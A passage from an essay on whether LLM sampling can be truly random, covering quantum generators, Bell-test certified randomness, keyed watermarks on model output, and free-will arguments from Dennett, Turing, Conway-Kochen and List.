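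A system can also appear to make fresh draws without doing so. If a sampler calls RDRAND for every token, each call returns a new number, but the deterministic generator computes these numbers from the last noise it received. RDSEED is better in this respect, although Intel's chip keeps finished bits in a small buffer, so a number may exist a moment before the program requests it. *Seed Hijacking of LLM Sampling and Quantum Random Number Defense* (You, Yang and colleagues, May 2026) and *DiffusionHijack* (You, Zheng and colleagues, May 2026) propose using quantum generators for sampling in language and image models. Both systems take their numbers from a pool of 50 million that the device filled in advance. To leave a token undetermined until the network has computed its probabilities, a system would have to measure the noise after computing the logits.

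Even a late draw may not affect which token is chosen. If a top-p filter has removed every candidate except "tea", any number from the generator gives "tea".

### Generators built around a quantum measurement

Designers of quantum generators try to make a known quantum effect the main source of the noise. The simplest version sends single particles of light, photons, at a half-silvered mirror called a beam splitter. Quantum mechanics describes a photon after the mirror as a combination of both paths:

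$$|\psi\rangle = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,|\text{transmitted}\rangle + \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,|\text{reflected}\rangle$$

The Born rule connects this description with experiments by giving each result a probability equal to the square of its coefficient. Here, both probabilities are 1/2. Detectors on the two paths record the result as a 0 or a 1.

Faster devices use vacuum fluctuations, the unavoidable variation that, according to quantum mechanics, the electromagnetic field has even where there is no light. The device sends a laser beam into one side of a beam splitter and nothing into the other, measures the two output beams, and subtracts one reading from the other. Variations in the laser's brightness affect both beams equally and cancel. The remaining variation comes from the empty side of the beam splitter, apart from noise in the electronics, and the device converts it into bits.

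Real mirrors do not split light exactly in half, and detectors and amplifiers add thermal noise, so quantum generators also need conditioning. Pironio and colleagues note that the maker of a sealed device could have generated the numbers in advance and stored them in it. A buyer could not rule this out with any statistical test on the numbers.

### What a Bell test can rule out

A Bell test, named after the physicist John Bell, can exclude a stored list without anyone's opening the device. It uses two stations that share entangled particles, which are particles that quantum mechanics can describe only jointly. In each trial, each station receives a setting, 0 or 1, and returns a result, +1 or −1. For settings $x$ and $y$, let $E_{xy}$ be the probability that the two results agree minus the probability that they differ. The version by Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt, known as CHSH, combines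 the four possible pairs of settings:

$$I = E_{00} + E_{01} + E_{10} - E_{11}$$

Suppose the results come from a stored list. Before the trial, the first station holds an answer for each of its settings, $a_0$ and $a_1$, and the second holds $b_0$ and $b_1$. For that trial, the four products combine as

$$a_0b_0 + a_0b_1 + a_1b_0 - a_1b_1 = a_0(b_0+b_1) + a_1(b_0-b_1)$$

All four answers are +1 or −1, so either $b_0$ and $b_1$ are equal and the second bracket is zero, or they are opposite and the first bracket is zero. The other bracket is +2 or −2, and so is the total. If the lists vary from trial to trial, the average still lies between −2 and 2, so $I$ can't exceed 2, apart from statistical fluctuations.

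Entangled particles can exceed it. For a suitable pair, quantum mechanics predicts that $E$ is the cosine of the angle between the two measurement directions. If the first station uses 0° and 90° and the second uses 45° and −45°, three of the angles are 45° and the last, for settings 1 and 1, is 135°. The first three correlations are then about 0.707 and the fourth is −0.707, which gives

$$I = 4 \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} = 2\sqrt{2} \approx 2.83$$

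This is the highest value that quantum mechanics allows. Aaronson's *Randomness Rules in Quantum Mechanics* also treats the test as a game. Two players who cannot communicate win if their answers agree, unless both settings are 1, in which case their answers must differ. They win at most 75% of the time with any list of answers prepared in advance, but can win about 85% of the time with entangled particles.

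A value above 2 shows that the results were not all fixed in advance, given two assumptions. The setting at one station must not affect the result at the other. The settings must also be unconnected with whatever is inside the devices, because a device with information about the coming settings could contain a list of results prepared for them. The settings need not be undetermined themselves, so a pseudorandom generator would do, provided that nothing links its seed to the devices.

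A higher score also limits how well anyone could predict the results. Pironio and colleagues show that if neither station's setting can affect the other's results, the probability of predicting a trial correctly is at most

$$p_{\max} \le \frac{3}{2} - \frac{I}{4}$$

At a score of 2, the limit is 1, so the results could be completely predictable. At 2.83, the limit is about 0.79. The limit is tighter if we assume all of quantum mechanics.

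### The experiments

Pironio and colleagues carried out the first such experiment with two ytterbium ions in separate vacuum chambers about a metre apart. Random number generators chose the settings, and the apparatus recorded a result in every trial, so missing results could not create a false violation. Entangling the ions rarely worked, so the team needed about a month to collect 3,016 trials. They calculated that any theory in which the results depended only on local conditions had a probability of at most 0.00077 of reaching the observed score of 2.414.

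From this they certified 42 new random bits at 99% confidence. The yield was small because the low number of trials left a large statistical margin. Choosing the settings had used two random bits per trial, or 6,032 in all. The chambers were close enough for a signal at the speed of light to cross between them during a trial. The team relied on the physical separation of the ions and checked the data for signs of influence.

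Later experiments closed that gap. *Experimentally Generated Random Numbers Certified by the Impossibility of Superluminal Signaling* (2017) reports a test with photons and calls the results unpredictable in any physical theory that allows independent choices of settings and forbids signals faster than light. The later version, *Experimentally Generated Randomness Certified by the Impossibility of Superluminal Signals* (2018), reports 1,024 bits that are uniform to within $10^{-12}$.

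A research group in Boulder, Colorado, has since turned the method into a public service. *Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage* (Kavuri, Palfree and colleagues, 2024) describes two stations 110 metres apart that measure the polarisation of entangled photons. A hardware generator at each station picks the measurement setting while the photons are on their way. Light takes about 370 nanoseconds to travel between the stations, and each device must give its result within about 260 nanoseconds, so no ordinary signal about one setting can reach the other station in time.

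The equipment runs about 250,000 trials a second. Most contribute very little entropy, and gathering the 820 bits that the procedure needs takes about 11 seconds on average. The team collects data for a minute, or 15 million trials, then extracts 512 nearly uniform bits using a separate random seed. Three independent parties record the steps in linked logs, so that none of them can change the history without detection. In the first 40 days, starting in October 2023, the procedure succeeded in 7,434 of 7,454 attempts.

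Kavuri and colleagues say the certificate depends on four assumptions: signals cannot travel faster than light, the settings are independent of the devices, the measurements of time and distance are accurate, and the recording equipment is secure and records results faithfully. The first two are claims about nature, while the last two are ordinary engineering conditions that an auditor could check.

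In *Certified randomness using a trapped-ion quantum processor*, Liu, Shaydulin and colleagues (2025) wanted to certify random numbers without a Bell test. The numbers come from a quantum computer that belongs to someone else and that the customer uses over the internet. The machine, built by Quantinuum, has 56 qubits, each of which gives a 0 or a 1 when measured. The customer sends it a randomly chosen sequence of quantum operations, called a circuit, and asks for one 56-bit string from the circuit's output.

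An ideal quantum computer gives some strings more often than others, in a pattern that a conventional supercomputer can calculate only slowly. The team calculated it for 1,522 of the answers and scored them with the formula

$$\text{XEB} = \frac{2^{56}}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i - 1$$

where $m$ is the number of answers checked and $p_i$ is the probability that an ideal machine would give answer $i$. Strings picked without regard to the circuit score about 0, and an ideal machine scores about 1. Quantinuum's machine scored 0.32, just above the pass mark of 0.3. It took 2.15 seconds per answer on average, while Frontier, the most powerful supercomputer at the time, would have needed about 100 seconds to simulate one circuit exactly.

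A dishonest company might still simulate some circuits and use a quantum computer only for the rest. Liu and colleagues calculated that a company with four times the power of Frontier would need at least 1,297 real quantum answers among the 30,010 to pass. Counting only that many, they got a total of 71,313 bits of entropy. The seed for the circuits had just 32 bits. By the counting argument, a deterministic program could not have produced more than 32 bits of entropy from that seed, so the rest had to come from another source.

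The certificate depends on how much computing power a cheater might have. At the same level of confidence, Liu and colleagues could certify practically nothing against a company with six times the computing power of Frontier. They also considered only a restricted set of cheating strategies. *Further Statistical Study of NISQ Experiments* (2025) raises a separate concern about the small samples in an earlier Quantinuum experiment, 20 to 100 strings per circuit. It calls this concern especially relevant to certified randomness. Liu and colleagues collected only one string per circuit, so they could check the pattern across circuits but not within a single circuit.

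The speed of available supercomputers cannot affect whether the past determined a bit. The Quantinuum experiment gives evidence that quantum measurements produced many of the answers, but the claim that such measurements are random depends on quantum mechanics. The Bell experiments test more, because they rule out a class of deterministic explanations even if quantum mechanics is not the final theory.

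None of these sources produces random bits fast enough for a chatbot. If a sampler used 32 bits for each token, the 42 bits from the ion experiment would be enough for one token. The Colorado service usually takes three and a half to five and a half minutes to publish 512 bits, enough for 16 tokens. The Quantinuum run yielded about one bit a second. A system that needs fresh physical randomness would in practice use an uncertified device.

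### What each interpretation implies about the next bit

According to Pironio and colleagues, a Bell violation means that the world can be deterministic only if influences pass between distant stations, and that it is inherently random if such influences are impossible. Other physicists avoid both conclusions by rejecting a different assumption. The main interpretations of quantum mechanics therefore fit the same experimental results but differ on whether the next bit was already determined.

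According to most textbooks, a measurement collapses the quantum state at random to one of the possible results, with probabilities given by the Born rule. This account is vague about what counts as a measurement. The physicists Ghirardi, Rimini and Weber instead proposed a definite law, under which every particle has a tiny chance at each moment of suddenly becoming localised. This almost never happens to a single particle, but a detector contains so many that one becomes localised almost at once, and the rest of the detector becomes localised with it. The next bit is undetermined until then. The results at two distant stations are still linked, but the setting at one doesn't affect the chances at the other, as the certificate requires.

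On Bohmian mechanics, particles always have exact positions, and a wave guides them. For a single particle without spin, the velocity is

$$v = \frac{\hbar}{m}\,\mathrm{Im}\!\left(\frac{\nabla\psi}{\psi}\right)$$

Here $\psi$ is the wave, $m$ is the particle's mass, $\hbar$ is Planck's constant divided by $2\pi$, and $\mathrm{Im}$ takes the imaginary part. The equation is deterministic. When an electron meets a barrier that lets half the wave through, an electron near the front of the wave passes and one near the back bounces off, so its starting position fixes the bit. For entangled particles, each one's velocity depends on where the other is at that moment, however far away, which is how Bohmian mechanics breaks the limit of 2. People can't send messages with this effect, or predict the bits, because they can never find out the positions more precisely than the Born rule allows. If Bohmian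 mechanics is true, Bell-certified numbers are determined even though no one can predict them.

On the many-worlds interpretation, the quantum state never collapses but evolves by a deterministic equation, and a measurement splits the world into branches, one for each result. A model that used the bit would write "tea" in one branch and "coffee" in another. Bell's argument does not apply, because it assumes that each measurement has a single result. The past and the laws allow only one future, which contains both words and a user reading each, though each user sees only one word and might feel that the past left open which word would appear. Some philosophers think that uncertainty about which branch one is in should be called chance, but it is not indeterminism in the sense at issue here.

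Superdeterminists reject the assumption that the settings are independent of the devices. They hold that the early universe fixed both the settings and the results, with the correlations that physicists observe. Gerard 't Hooft, whose version Aaronson discusses briefly, is the best-known defender. Critics object that the correlation would have to hold for any method of choosing settings, whether physicists used a hardware generator, the digits of pi or light from a distant star. If nature worked like that, doctors couldn't trust drug trials, because the coin tosses that assigned the patients might have been linked to their health from the start. Defenders reply that an unknown law might produce the correlations without affecting ordinary experiments. Until someone states such a law and tests it, superdeterminism seems the least credible of the deterministic options.

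| Interpretation | How the next bit comes about | Do the past and the laws fix it? | How a Bell score above 2 is possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse theories | The quantum state jumps at random to 0 or 1 | No | The results do not exist in advance |
| Bohmian mechanics | Exact particle positions and the guiding wave produce it | Yes | A distant setting can affect the result |
| Many worlds | Both values occur, in different branches | Yes, for the world as a whole | Measurements have no single result |
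| Superdeterminism | Early conditions fix it along with the settings | Yes | The settings are linked to the devices |

Collecting more numbers from a generator will not show which of these interpretations is right. Bohmian mechanics and many worlds give the same predictions as the textbook account for every device described here. The law of Ghirardi, Rimini and Weber predicts slight differences, such as a faint warming of matter, but physicists have looked for them and so far found none.

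Conway and Kochen's Free Will Theorem, which Aaronson also discusses, states roughly that if the past does not fix which settings the experimenters choose, it does not fix how the particles respond either. This premise is stronger than the independence that a Bell test needs, and anyone who doubts it does not have to accept the conclusion. The theorem also uses "free" to mean only that something is not fixed by the past. *Quantum randomness and free will* (Mandayam Nayakar and Srikanth, 2010) describes the particles' freedom as freedom without control.

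Whether a quantum generator's bits are undetermined depends on which interpretation of quantum mechanics is true, and the same probably holds for Intel's latch. If Bohmian mechanics is true, both devices' bits are determined. If a collapse theory is true, the beam splitter's bits are undetermined, and many of the latch's bits probably are too, because quantum events in the circuit help tip it into one state or the other. The quantum generator's advantage is that engineers can calculate how much of its output comes from the quantum effect.

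If a collapse theory of quantum mechanics is true, even a seed taken from the clock might have been undetermined at some earlier time. A few chance events in a user's nerves could change the nanosecond at which she presses a key, and so change the seed. The batches on a server might have been undetermined for the same reason.

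## Can truly random numbers do anything for an agent that pseudorandom numbers cannot?

Even if quantum devices do supply undetermined numbers, someone watching a machine use them could not normally tell. The mathematician Alan Turing made this point in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He described a "digital computer with a random element", which throws a die, or does something equivalent electronically, and acts on the result. A machine whose choices depended on the digits of π would have a similar effect.

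In the drinks example, the digits 0 to 4 could stand for "tea", 5 to 7 for "coffee", and 8 and 9 for "water". The first ten decimals of π, 1415926535, would then give "tea" three times, followed by "coffee", "water", "tea", "coffee", "coffee", "tea" and "coffee", and nothing about this list suggests a formula.

Turing wrote that he would not describe a computer with a random element as having free will, though some people did. In a 1951 radio broadcast quoted by the philosopher Diane Proudfoot, he said that a machine might appear to have free will if it were connected to a roulette wheel or a supply of radium. He added that this was not really necessary, because it is easy to design a machine whose behaviour looks random to anyone who doesn't know how it works.

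Turing's claim has a weakness, which his word "normally" allows for. Anyone who suspects that the machine uses π can check the digits against its choices and then predict every later choice. A better imitation of chance would have to stay unpredictable even to observers who look for the formula.

### When no test can tell the difference

Cryptographers have defined what such an imitation must achieve. Suppose a generator $G$ stretches a seed of $n$ bits into a longer string of $m$ bits. Its output is computationally indistinguishable from true randomness if, for every efficient test $D$,

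$$\Big|\Pr_{s}[D(G(s)) = 1] - \Pr_{r}[D(r) = 1]\Big| \le \varepsilon(n)$$

Here $s$ is a seed picked uniformly at random and $r$ is a truly random string of $m$ bits. The test $D$ can be any program that reads a string and returns 1 or 0 in a running time that grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. The bound $\varepsilon(n)$ must eventually shrink faster than 1 divided by any power of $n$. So every such test returns 1 almost equally often for pseudorandom and truly random strings.

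A randomness test can reject the digits of π by computing π and comparing. A good pseudorandom generator passes only because its seed isn't available to the test.

On any task that a computer can simulate and score efficiently, an agent will perform almost exactly as well with a generator that meets this definition as with true randomness. Suppose that a program gets out of mazes 60% of the time with truly random numbers and 50% of the time with numbers from $G$. We could then build a test that takes a string of unknown origin, runs the program with it in a simulated maze, and returns 1 if the program gets out. The two probabilities in the formula would differ by 0.1, so $G$ would not meet the definition. The same reasoning applies to any other task of this kind.

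The argument assumes that the seed is unpredictable, that nothing in the agent's surroundings depends on it, and that the test has limited computing power. With unlimited time, a test could run $G$ on every possible seed and check whether the string appears among the results. Trying every 128-bit seed at a trillion seeds a second would take about ten billion billion years.

Nobody has proved that any generator meets the definition. A proof would also show that P is not equal to NP, which would settle a famous open problem in mathematics. Cryptographers rely on generators that have withstood years of attempts to break them, but some samplers use weaker ones. Anyone who sees 624 consecutive numbers from the Mersenne Twister, which PyTorch uses on CPUs, can calculate its state and everything it will produce next. A chatbot's users see only tokens, which reveal much less about the generator's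 state.

### Watermarks that use a secret key

Some companies deliberately make a model's choices depend on a secret key, so that they can recognise its text later. Scott Aaronson designed such a watermark in 2022, while he was working at OpenAI. A keyed function takes the last few tokens and a candidate for the next one, and returns a number $r_i$ between 0 and 1 for that candidate. If $p_i$ is the candidate's probability, the system picks

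$$\text{token} = \arg\max_i \; r_i^{1/p_i}$$

This is the Gumbel-max rule in another form, so each token is still chosen with its softmax probability as long as the keyed numbers behave like random ones. The three numbers that gave "tea" earlier (0.6875, 0.625 and 0.3125) now give values of about 0.47, 0.21 and 0.003, and "tea" is chosen again.

To check a text, the company recomputes $r$ for each token and adds up the values of $-\ln(1-r)$, which nobody can do without the key. In text that someone else wrote, these values average 1 per token. The watermarking rule favours tokens with high values of $r$, so the average rises to 1.5 for tokens that had a probability of 0.5, and to about 2.9 for tokens that had a probability of 0.1. After 200 tokens with a probability of 0.5, the total would be about 300 instead of 200, and chance would rarely move it by more than 30.

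Google's SynthID-Text instead uses an ordinary sampler to draw several candidates from the model's probabilities, then uses the key to choose among them. It compares the candidates in pairs over several rounds. In each round, a function of the key and the previous four tokens gives every candidate a score, often just 0 or 1, and the higher-scoring candidate in each pair advances.

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) reports a test of the system on live users of Google's chatbot Gemini. Across about 20 million watermarked and unwatermarked responses, the rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down differed by about 0.01% and 0.02% respectively, and neither difference was statistically significant.

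The experiment shows that users did not like the watermarked answers noticeably less. But it is a weak test of whether anyone could tell them from unwatermarked ones, because users giving a thumbs up or down are not looking for a watermark. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen et al., 2024) presents statistical tests that detect three common families of watermark with only ordinary access to a model, and concludes that current schemes are easier to detect than people had believed.

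Repetition can reveal a simple watermark. If the keyed numbers depend only on the last few tokens, the same tokens always give the same numbers. Under Aaronson's rule, a model choosing a drink after exactly the same words would output "tea" every time, even though its probability is 0.5. In a two-candidate version of Google's contest, if the key gives "tea" a score of 1 and the other drinks 0, "tea" wins whenever at least one of the candidates is "tea", which happens 75% of the time. Google's system reduces the problem by not marking a token if the same four tokens have already appeared in the text.

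Christ, Gunn and Zamir went further in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (2023). Their scheme starts using the key only once the text so far is unpredictable enough that the same context is very unlikely to recur. They proved that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient test can detect the watermark without the key.

Pseudorandom numbers are more useful than truly random ones for this purpose. A company that sampled with fresh quantum numbers would have to store all of them to recognise its own text this way.

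### Dennett's challenge

Daniel Dennett, a compatibilist, used the similarity between the two kinds of number to challenge libertarians. In his 1978 essay *On Giving Libertarians What They Say They Want*, he first offers them a model of decision-making that includes chance. Something in the person generates considerations, partly at random. The person then rejects the irrelevant ones, weighs the rest, and acts on the result. Mele's later view, which allows chance to affect which beliefs come to mind, has the same structure.

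In Dennett's example, Jones must choose between jobs at Swarthmore and the University of Chicago. She thinks of six considerations and, based on these, accepts the Swarthmore job. Afterwards she thinks of a seventh that would have made her choose Chicago. If it was undetermined whether the seventh would occur to her in time, her decision was undetermined too, yet she would have had good reasons for either choice.

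Dennett lists several advantages of this model. People have limited time, so generating some considerations at random and testing them may be more efficient than searching for them all. Education can change which considerations are likely to occur to someone without fixing what she decides. Above all, he thinks it explains why we feel we are the authors of our decisions, since we select intelligently from a supply of partly random ideas, as an inventor does.

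He then asks whether any of these advantages requires real indeterminism. Programmers who want random numbers need only a patternless sequence, and a deterministic generator can supply one. Considerations might equally occur to Jones because of something irrelevant, such as what she had for breakfast. Suppose she thinks of the seventh consideration only if the toy generator's next number is at least 0.5. With seed 7 the number is 0.375 and she goes to Swarthmore, and with seed 8 it is 0.6875 and she goes to Chicago. In both cases she weighs her reasons just as she would if a decaying atom had determined whether the thought occurred to her.

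"Patternless" is a little too strong, since a generator's formula is itself a pattern. The argument works with the cryptographers' definition instead, because Jones needs only numbers whose pattern doesn't affect how well she deliberates.

Dennett's *Elbow Room* (1984) applies the idea to opportunity by comparing two lotteries. In the first, the organisers sell all the tickets and then draw the winner. In the second, they draw the winning number, seal it in an envelope, and then sell the tickets. Some people feel that the second lottery is unfair because the winning ticket is already settled. Dennett replies that everyone who buys a ticket has the same chance in both. He suggests that if determinism is true, it is as though all our lottery tickets had been drawn long ago and we received them as we needed them.

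He is right about fairness, provided that nobody can open the envelope. But the early draw fixes less than determinism would. It fixes which ticket wins, while who wins still depends on who buys that ticket. In a deterministic world, the past would also have fixed every purchase. A libertarian could accept that the second lottery is fair and still say that it leaves open what matters, which is what people choose to do. The first lottery doesn't help libertarians much either, since a late draw gives the buyers no more control over who wins.

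Christopher Taylor and Dennett later extended the challenge from lotteries to skills. In passages quoted in the Information Philosopher's *Who's Afraid of Indeterminism?*, they describe a computer that uses a pseudorandom generator to play a long and varied series of chess games. If someone switches the computer off and restarts the program, it plays exactly the same games again. They think real chance would add no worthwhile opportunities or abilities.

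Taylor and Dennett would judge whether a program could have castled in a game it lost by looking at how it behaves in slightly different circumstances, such as with a different number from the generator. A program that castles in many such cases has an ability that a badly written one lacks, and this explains its results better than determinism does. Programmers do use "could have" in this sense. For van Inwagen, though, the similar games would be like the roads that run near the traveller's own without connecting to it. They show what the program can do in other circumstances, but he asks whether anything else was possible in the actual ones.

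### Random numbers on a list

The mathematicians John Conway and Simon Kochen give a separate argument that it doesn't matter when random numbers are generated. Their paper *The Free Will Theorem* discusses theories in which particles respond by chance. The random numbers in such a theory might arise only when a particle needs them, but Conway and Kochen say "it will plainly make no difference" if they come from a list made in advance.

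This is correct for a single program, as the random tape of a probabilistic Turing machine showed. According to Proudfoot, Turing proposed giving learning machines a tape of random figures to use in their choices. An experimenter could guide a machine's development by faking the figures at, for example, ten places. About one in 1,024 machines with a truly random tape would have the same ten figures and develop equally well.

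The claim is less secure for two particles far apart, the case the theorem covers. *What Does the Free Will Theorem Actually Prove?* (2009) objects that Conway and Kochen never checked whether replacing chance with a list preserves all their assumptions. One assumption, which they call MIN, is roughly that the setting at one station does not affect the result at the other. A theory that uses chance can satisfy a version of MIN that the equivalent theory with a list would violate.

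Collapse theories, for example, allow a Bell score above 2 without the setting at one station changing the chances of each result at the other. For a list of predetermined results to give the same score, some entries for one station would have to depend on the setting at the other, unless the settings were linked to the list.

This is a real difference between numbers that arise when needed and numbers that already exist, and it has a practical effect. Players who share entangled particles can win the Bell game more often than players who share any list of numbers. The advantage comes from entanglement and not from randomness alone, because a list of truly random numbers works no better in this game than a pseudorandom one. An agent that makes a decision in one place gains nothing from entanglement.

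Aaronson suggests in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) that Conway and Kochen's free will theorem would be better named the "freshly-generated randomness theorem", because dice-throwing machines could replace the experimenters. Conway and Kochen agree in *The Strong Free Will Theorem* (2008) that a program with a pseudorandom generator could choose the measurement settings. But they add that someone would still have to choose the generator freely, because a determinist could otherwise say that the early universe had fixed that choice too.

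### Opponents who know the seed

True randomness has a clearer advantage when someone is trying to predict the agent. In a talk published by Big Think, Dennett considers high-stakes rock-paper-scissors. A player who takes moves from a secret list of random numbers gives the opponent no pattern to exploit, but loses every round if the opponent sees the list.

Dennett thinks indeterminism appeals to people partly because they sense that a predictable person is easy to exploit, which leads philosophers to conclude that perfect unpredictability would be best. He replies that ordinary unpredictability is enough against ordinary opponents, and that only someone playing against God should want quantum indeterminacy. In *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom* (2019), he likewise holds that self-control requires privacy from people who would manipulate us, but does not depend on whether determinism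 is true.

The interpretations of quantum mechanics let us say exactly when an undetermined number would help. The table gives the share of rounds the best opponent would win if the player drew each move at the last moment.

| What the opponent knows | Good seeded generator | Quantum draws, if Bohmian mechanics is true | Quantum draws, if a collapse theory is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player's past moves | About a third | A third | A third |
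| Everything anyone could measure, including the seed | All | A third | A third |
| The complete state of the world and the laws | All | All | A third |

Quantum draws defeat an opponent who has found the seed, even if Bohmian mechanics is true and the past determined every draw. In that case, they still work because nobody can find out the particles' exact positions. Indeterminism itself makes a difference only in the bottom row, where the opponent could exist only if there is a God.

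Bob Doyle, who runs the Information Philosopher website, took up Dennett's challenge when Dennett invited him to a seminar on free will. In *Dennett's Indeterminism Challenge* (2010), published on the site, he gives five cases in which he thinks quantum chance is better than pseudorandomness. In the most convincing case, someone encrypts messages with numbers from a formula, and a clever enough eavesdropper could discover the formula and read the messages. Doyle reports that Dennett agrees.

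Cryptography supports this case. Suppose a sender XORs each bit of a message with a new bit of a truly random key and never reuses the key. Every message of that length is then equally compatible with what an eavesdropper sees, so no amount of computing will reveal the right one. If a 128-bit seed produced the key instead, there would be only $2^{128}$ possible keys, and for a long message probably just one of them would give readable text. An eavesdropper with unlimited time could find it by trying them all. No real eavesdropper has unlimited time, so most everyday encryption stretches a short secret key with a deterministic procedure. Even for the truly random key, the sender needs it to be one that no eavesdropper can learn, and a deterministic Bohmian world could provide that too.

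Doyle makes much the same argument about intelligent designers. If a formula drove the variation in living things, a designer with a big enough computer could work out the formula and control evolution, but nobody could control mutations caused by cosmic rays. The Information Philosopher's *Daniel Dennett's Compatibilism* quotes Dennett's view in *Elbow Room* that natural selection needs an "unpatterned" source of variation, not an "uncaused" one. Doyle replies that quantum randomness was available for billions of years before anyone wrote a generator, so there was no need for one to evolve. This may well be true of the source organisms actually used, but it doesn't show that a deterministic source would have worked less well.

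Another case comes from the debate over whether moral responsibility requires alternatives. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt imagined a controller who wants someone to make a particular choice and will intervene only if he sees that she is about to choose otherwise. If she makes that choice on her own, she seems responsible for it although she had no alternative. Doyle follows Kane's reply that, if her choice is undetermined until she makes it, the controller has no reliable sign of what she will choose. A controller who knew the seed of a pseudorandom chooser would have such a sign. The difference matters to the debate, but true randomness doesn't make the person any better at choosing.

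The two remaining cases are weaker. Doyle says that undetermined events would prevent Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that knows the whole present and all the laws, from predicting the future. This is true by the definition of indeterminism. He also argues that an idea is not new if the past contained the information needed to predict it. By that standard, a deterministic world contains no new ideas. But a pseudorandom search can still find a proof or a melody that nobody has thought of before, which is what people usually want from creativity.

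### What libertarians asked for

Libertarians can accept almost everything Dennett says about performance, because they never claimed that openness would make people better at chess. They think freedom requires openness, and a seeded generator does not give Jones any, however random its output looks.

Dennett concedes part of this in his essay. He writes that his model does little to relieve the worry that determinism is unfair, and that perhaps only a denial of determinism could relieve it or make sense of the idea that people create their lives over time out of real possibilities. He has made a strong case that deliberation works as well with pseudorandom numbers as with truly random ones, given a good generator and no opponent who knows the seed. But to conclude that libertarians have no reason to want more, he would also have to assume that free will depends only on how well a person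 deliberates and acts, which compatibilists accept and libertarians reject.

Some libertarians also think Dennett put the chance in the wrong place. According to the Information Philosopher's *What If?*, Kane said he had independently thought of a similar model but wanted "something more", because once the alternatives have occurred to a person, her character and values determine which she chooses. Replacing the generator with a quantum device would not answer that objection.

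The libertarian reply implies that if Jones could deliberate equally well with random or pseudorandom numbers, her freedom makes no observable difference to her behavior. Dennett doubted that even a complete study of her brain would clearly show which kind of generator it contained. The reply is still consistent, since a perfect forgery can look exactly like the original painting without being the original. But we know why a painting's origin matters. Libertarians have to explain what an undetermined origin gives Jones, since she has no more control over an undetermined number than over one from a formula.

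Turing saw a similar difficulty for machines. In the 1951 broadcast, he said that the feeling of free will might be an illusion, or that we might have free will even though our behaviour does not show it. In the second case, a machine that imitated us perfectly would still be "a mere sham". He said he did not know how we could ever decide between the two.

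## Can a model's choices be open while its hardware is deterministic?

A libertarian would say that a seeded generator leaves nothing open, because the past fixes every number it produces. Christian List (2014), in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, agrees that freedom requires more than one possible course of action but denies that deterministic machinery rules this out. On his view, whether a system is deterministic depends on the level at which we describe it. A person or a program could then have open options even if only one future is possible for the atoms or circuits underneath.

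If determinism is true, only one sequence of physical events can follow from the complete state of the world. Incompatibilists, who hold that free will and determinism conflict, conclude that only one action is possible for the agent. List points out that this conclusion also requires an assumption linking what is physically possible to what is possible for an agent, which he thinks is false.

List also rejects the simple compatibilist view that van Inwagen criticised, because on that view a woman would be able to do otherwise even if an obsession prevented her from choosing anything else. List requires the alternative itself to be possible, which is closer to what libertarians require.

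### One agent, two generator states

List uses "an agent's state" to mean a description of a person and her surroundings in psychological terms, such as what she believes and wants. The description leaves out the positions of her atoms, so many physical states correspond to one agent state, and two of those physical states can lead to different actions.

The drinks example shows how. Let $w$ be the prompt and $r$ the state of the toy generator, so that the pair $(w, r)$ describes the whole computation. If $F$ is the rule that takes the computation through one step, then

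$$F(w, 7) = (w + \text{tea},\ 6), \qquad F(w, 8) = (w + \text{coffee},\ 11)$$

Each pair has exactly one successor, as the induction proof requires. The prompt and the weights are the same in both cases, so the network computes the same probabilities, and anything we might call the model's beliefs or preferences is the same too. A description of the model as an agent would therefore leave out $r$. Write $\sigma$ for the function that takes a complete state to the agent state it produces, so that $\sigma(w, r) = w$. Then

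$$\sigma(w,7) = \sigma(w,8), \qquad \sigma(F(w,7)) \neq \sigma(F(w,8))$$

The agent state $w$ can lead to "tea" or to "coffee", although each of the two complete states allows only one outcome. In List's terms, the computation is deterministic at the lower level and indeterministic at the level of the agent.

List's full definition looks at histories instead of single states. A level is deterministic if any two possible histories that match up to some moment also match ever after. This has an odd consequence for seeded models. Once the toy model has picked "tea", "tea" and "coffee", which only seed 7 produces, the agent's own history leaves nothing open. A longer seed only delays this. (In his later work on AI, List mentions only the present state, but a language model's present state includes everything it has written so far.)

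List could avoid this in two ways. His definition covers every physically possible way of producing an agent state, so he could include machines that have the same history but a different generator. Or he could describe the agent more coarsely, by what it is trying to do rather than by its exact words, so that many texts would count as the same history.

Either move restores the openness, but that openness no longer depends on the sampler. If the description is coarse enough, an answer can be open even under greedy decoding, because two prompts that differ only by a comma might put the model in the same agent state and still lead to different words. A system can therefore have List's kind of openness whether it uses a seed, a quantum device or no random numbers at all.

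### Why List trusts the agent's level

The formal result shows only that the two levels can differ. List also needs a reason to think the agent's level is the right one for questions about freedom. He argues that the best scientific theory of a domain is our best guide to what exists in it. We should believe in electrons, for example, because physicists' theories include them. The best theories of human action, in his view, are psychologically refined versions of decision theory, and these give each person a set of options to choose from.

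He adds that removing an option can change what a theory predicts even if nobody would have chosen it. He finds this hard to understand unless people could, in some sense, have chosen the option.

But the same effect occurs in a seeded sampler. With seed 14, the toy generator gives 0.5625 and the sampler outputs "coffee". If a filter removes "water", the other two probabilities rise to 0.625 and 0.375, and the same number now gives "tea". Removing "water" changed the result even though that seed could not have produced "water". The effect requires only that the sampler uses the probability of "water" in its calculation, so it is not good evidence that an unchosen option was open.

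List finds further support in how people use the word "can". The linguist Angelika Kratzer argued that "can" always means "can, in view of something". In her example, a judge asks whether a murderer could have acted otherwise. A professor replies that the question makes no sense because, given the whole situation, the man could not have. Kratzer thinks the professor has misunderstood the judge, who was asking what the man could have done given only certain aspects of the situation. List takes these to be the aspects that a theory of agency describes. Knowles also defends compatibilism in *Free Will and Modal Responsibility* by arguing that what counts as possible depends on context, but calls List's agent-level version questionable.

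List accepts that science could undermine free will if psychologists found a deterministic theory on which people's beliefs, desires and circumstances allowed only one action each time. He thinks such a theory is unlikely, because factors such as genes and upbringing explain only part of the variation in behaviour.

### Could an AI system meet his conditions?

List applied his view to machines in *Can AI systems have free will?* (2024), which he revised in 2025. He proposes three conditions that are together necessary and sufficient for free will:

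- **Intentional agency:** the system acts towards goals, on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
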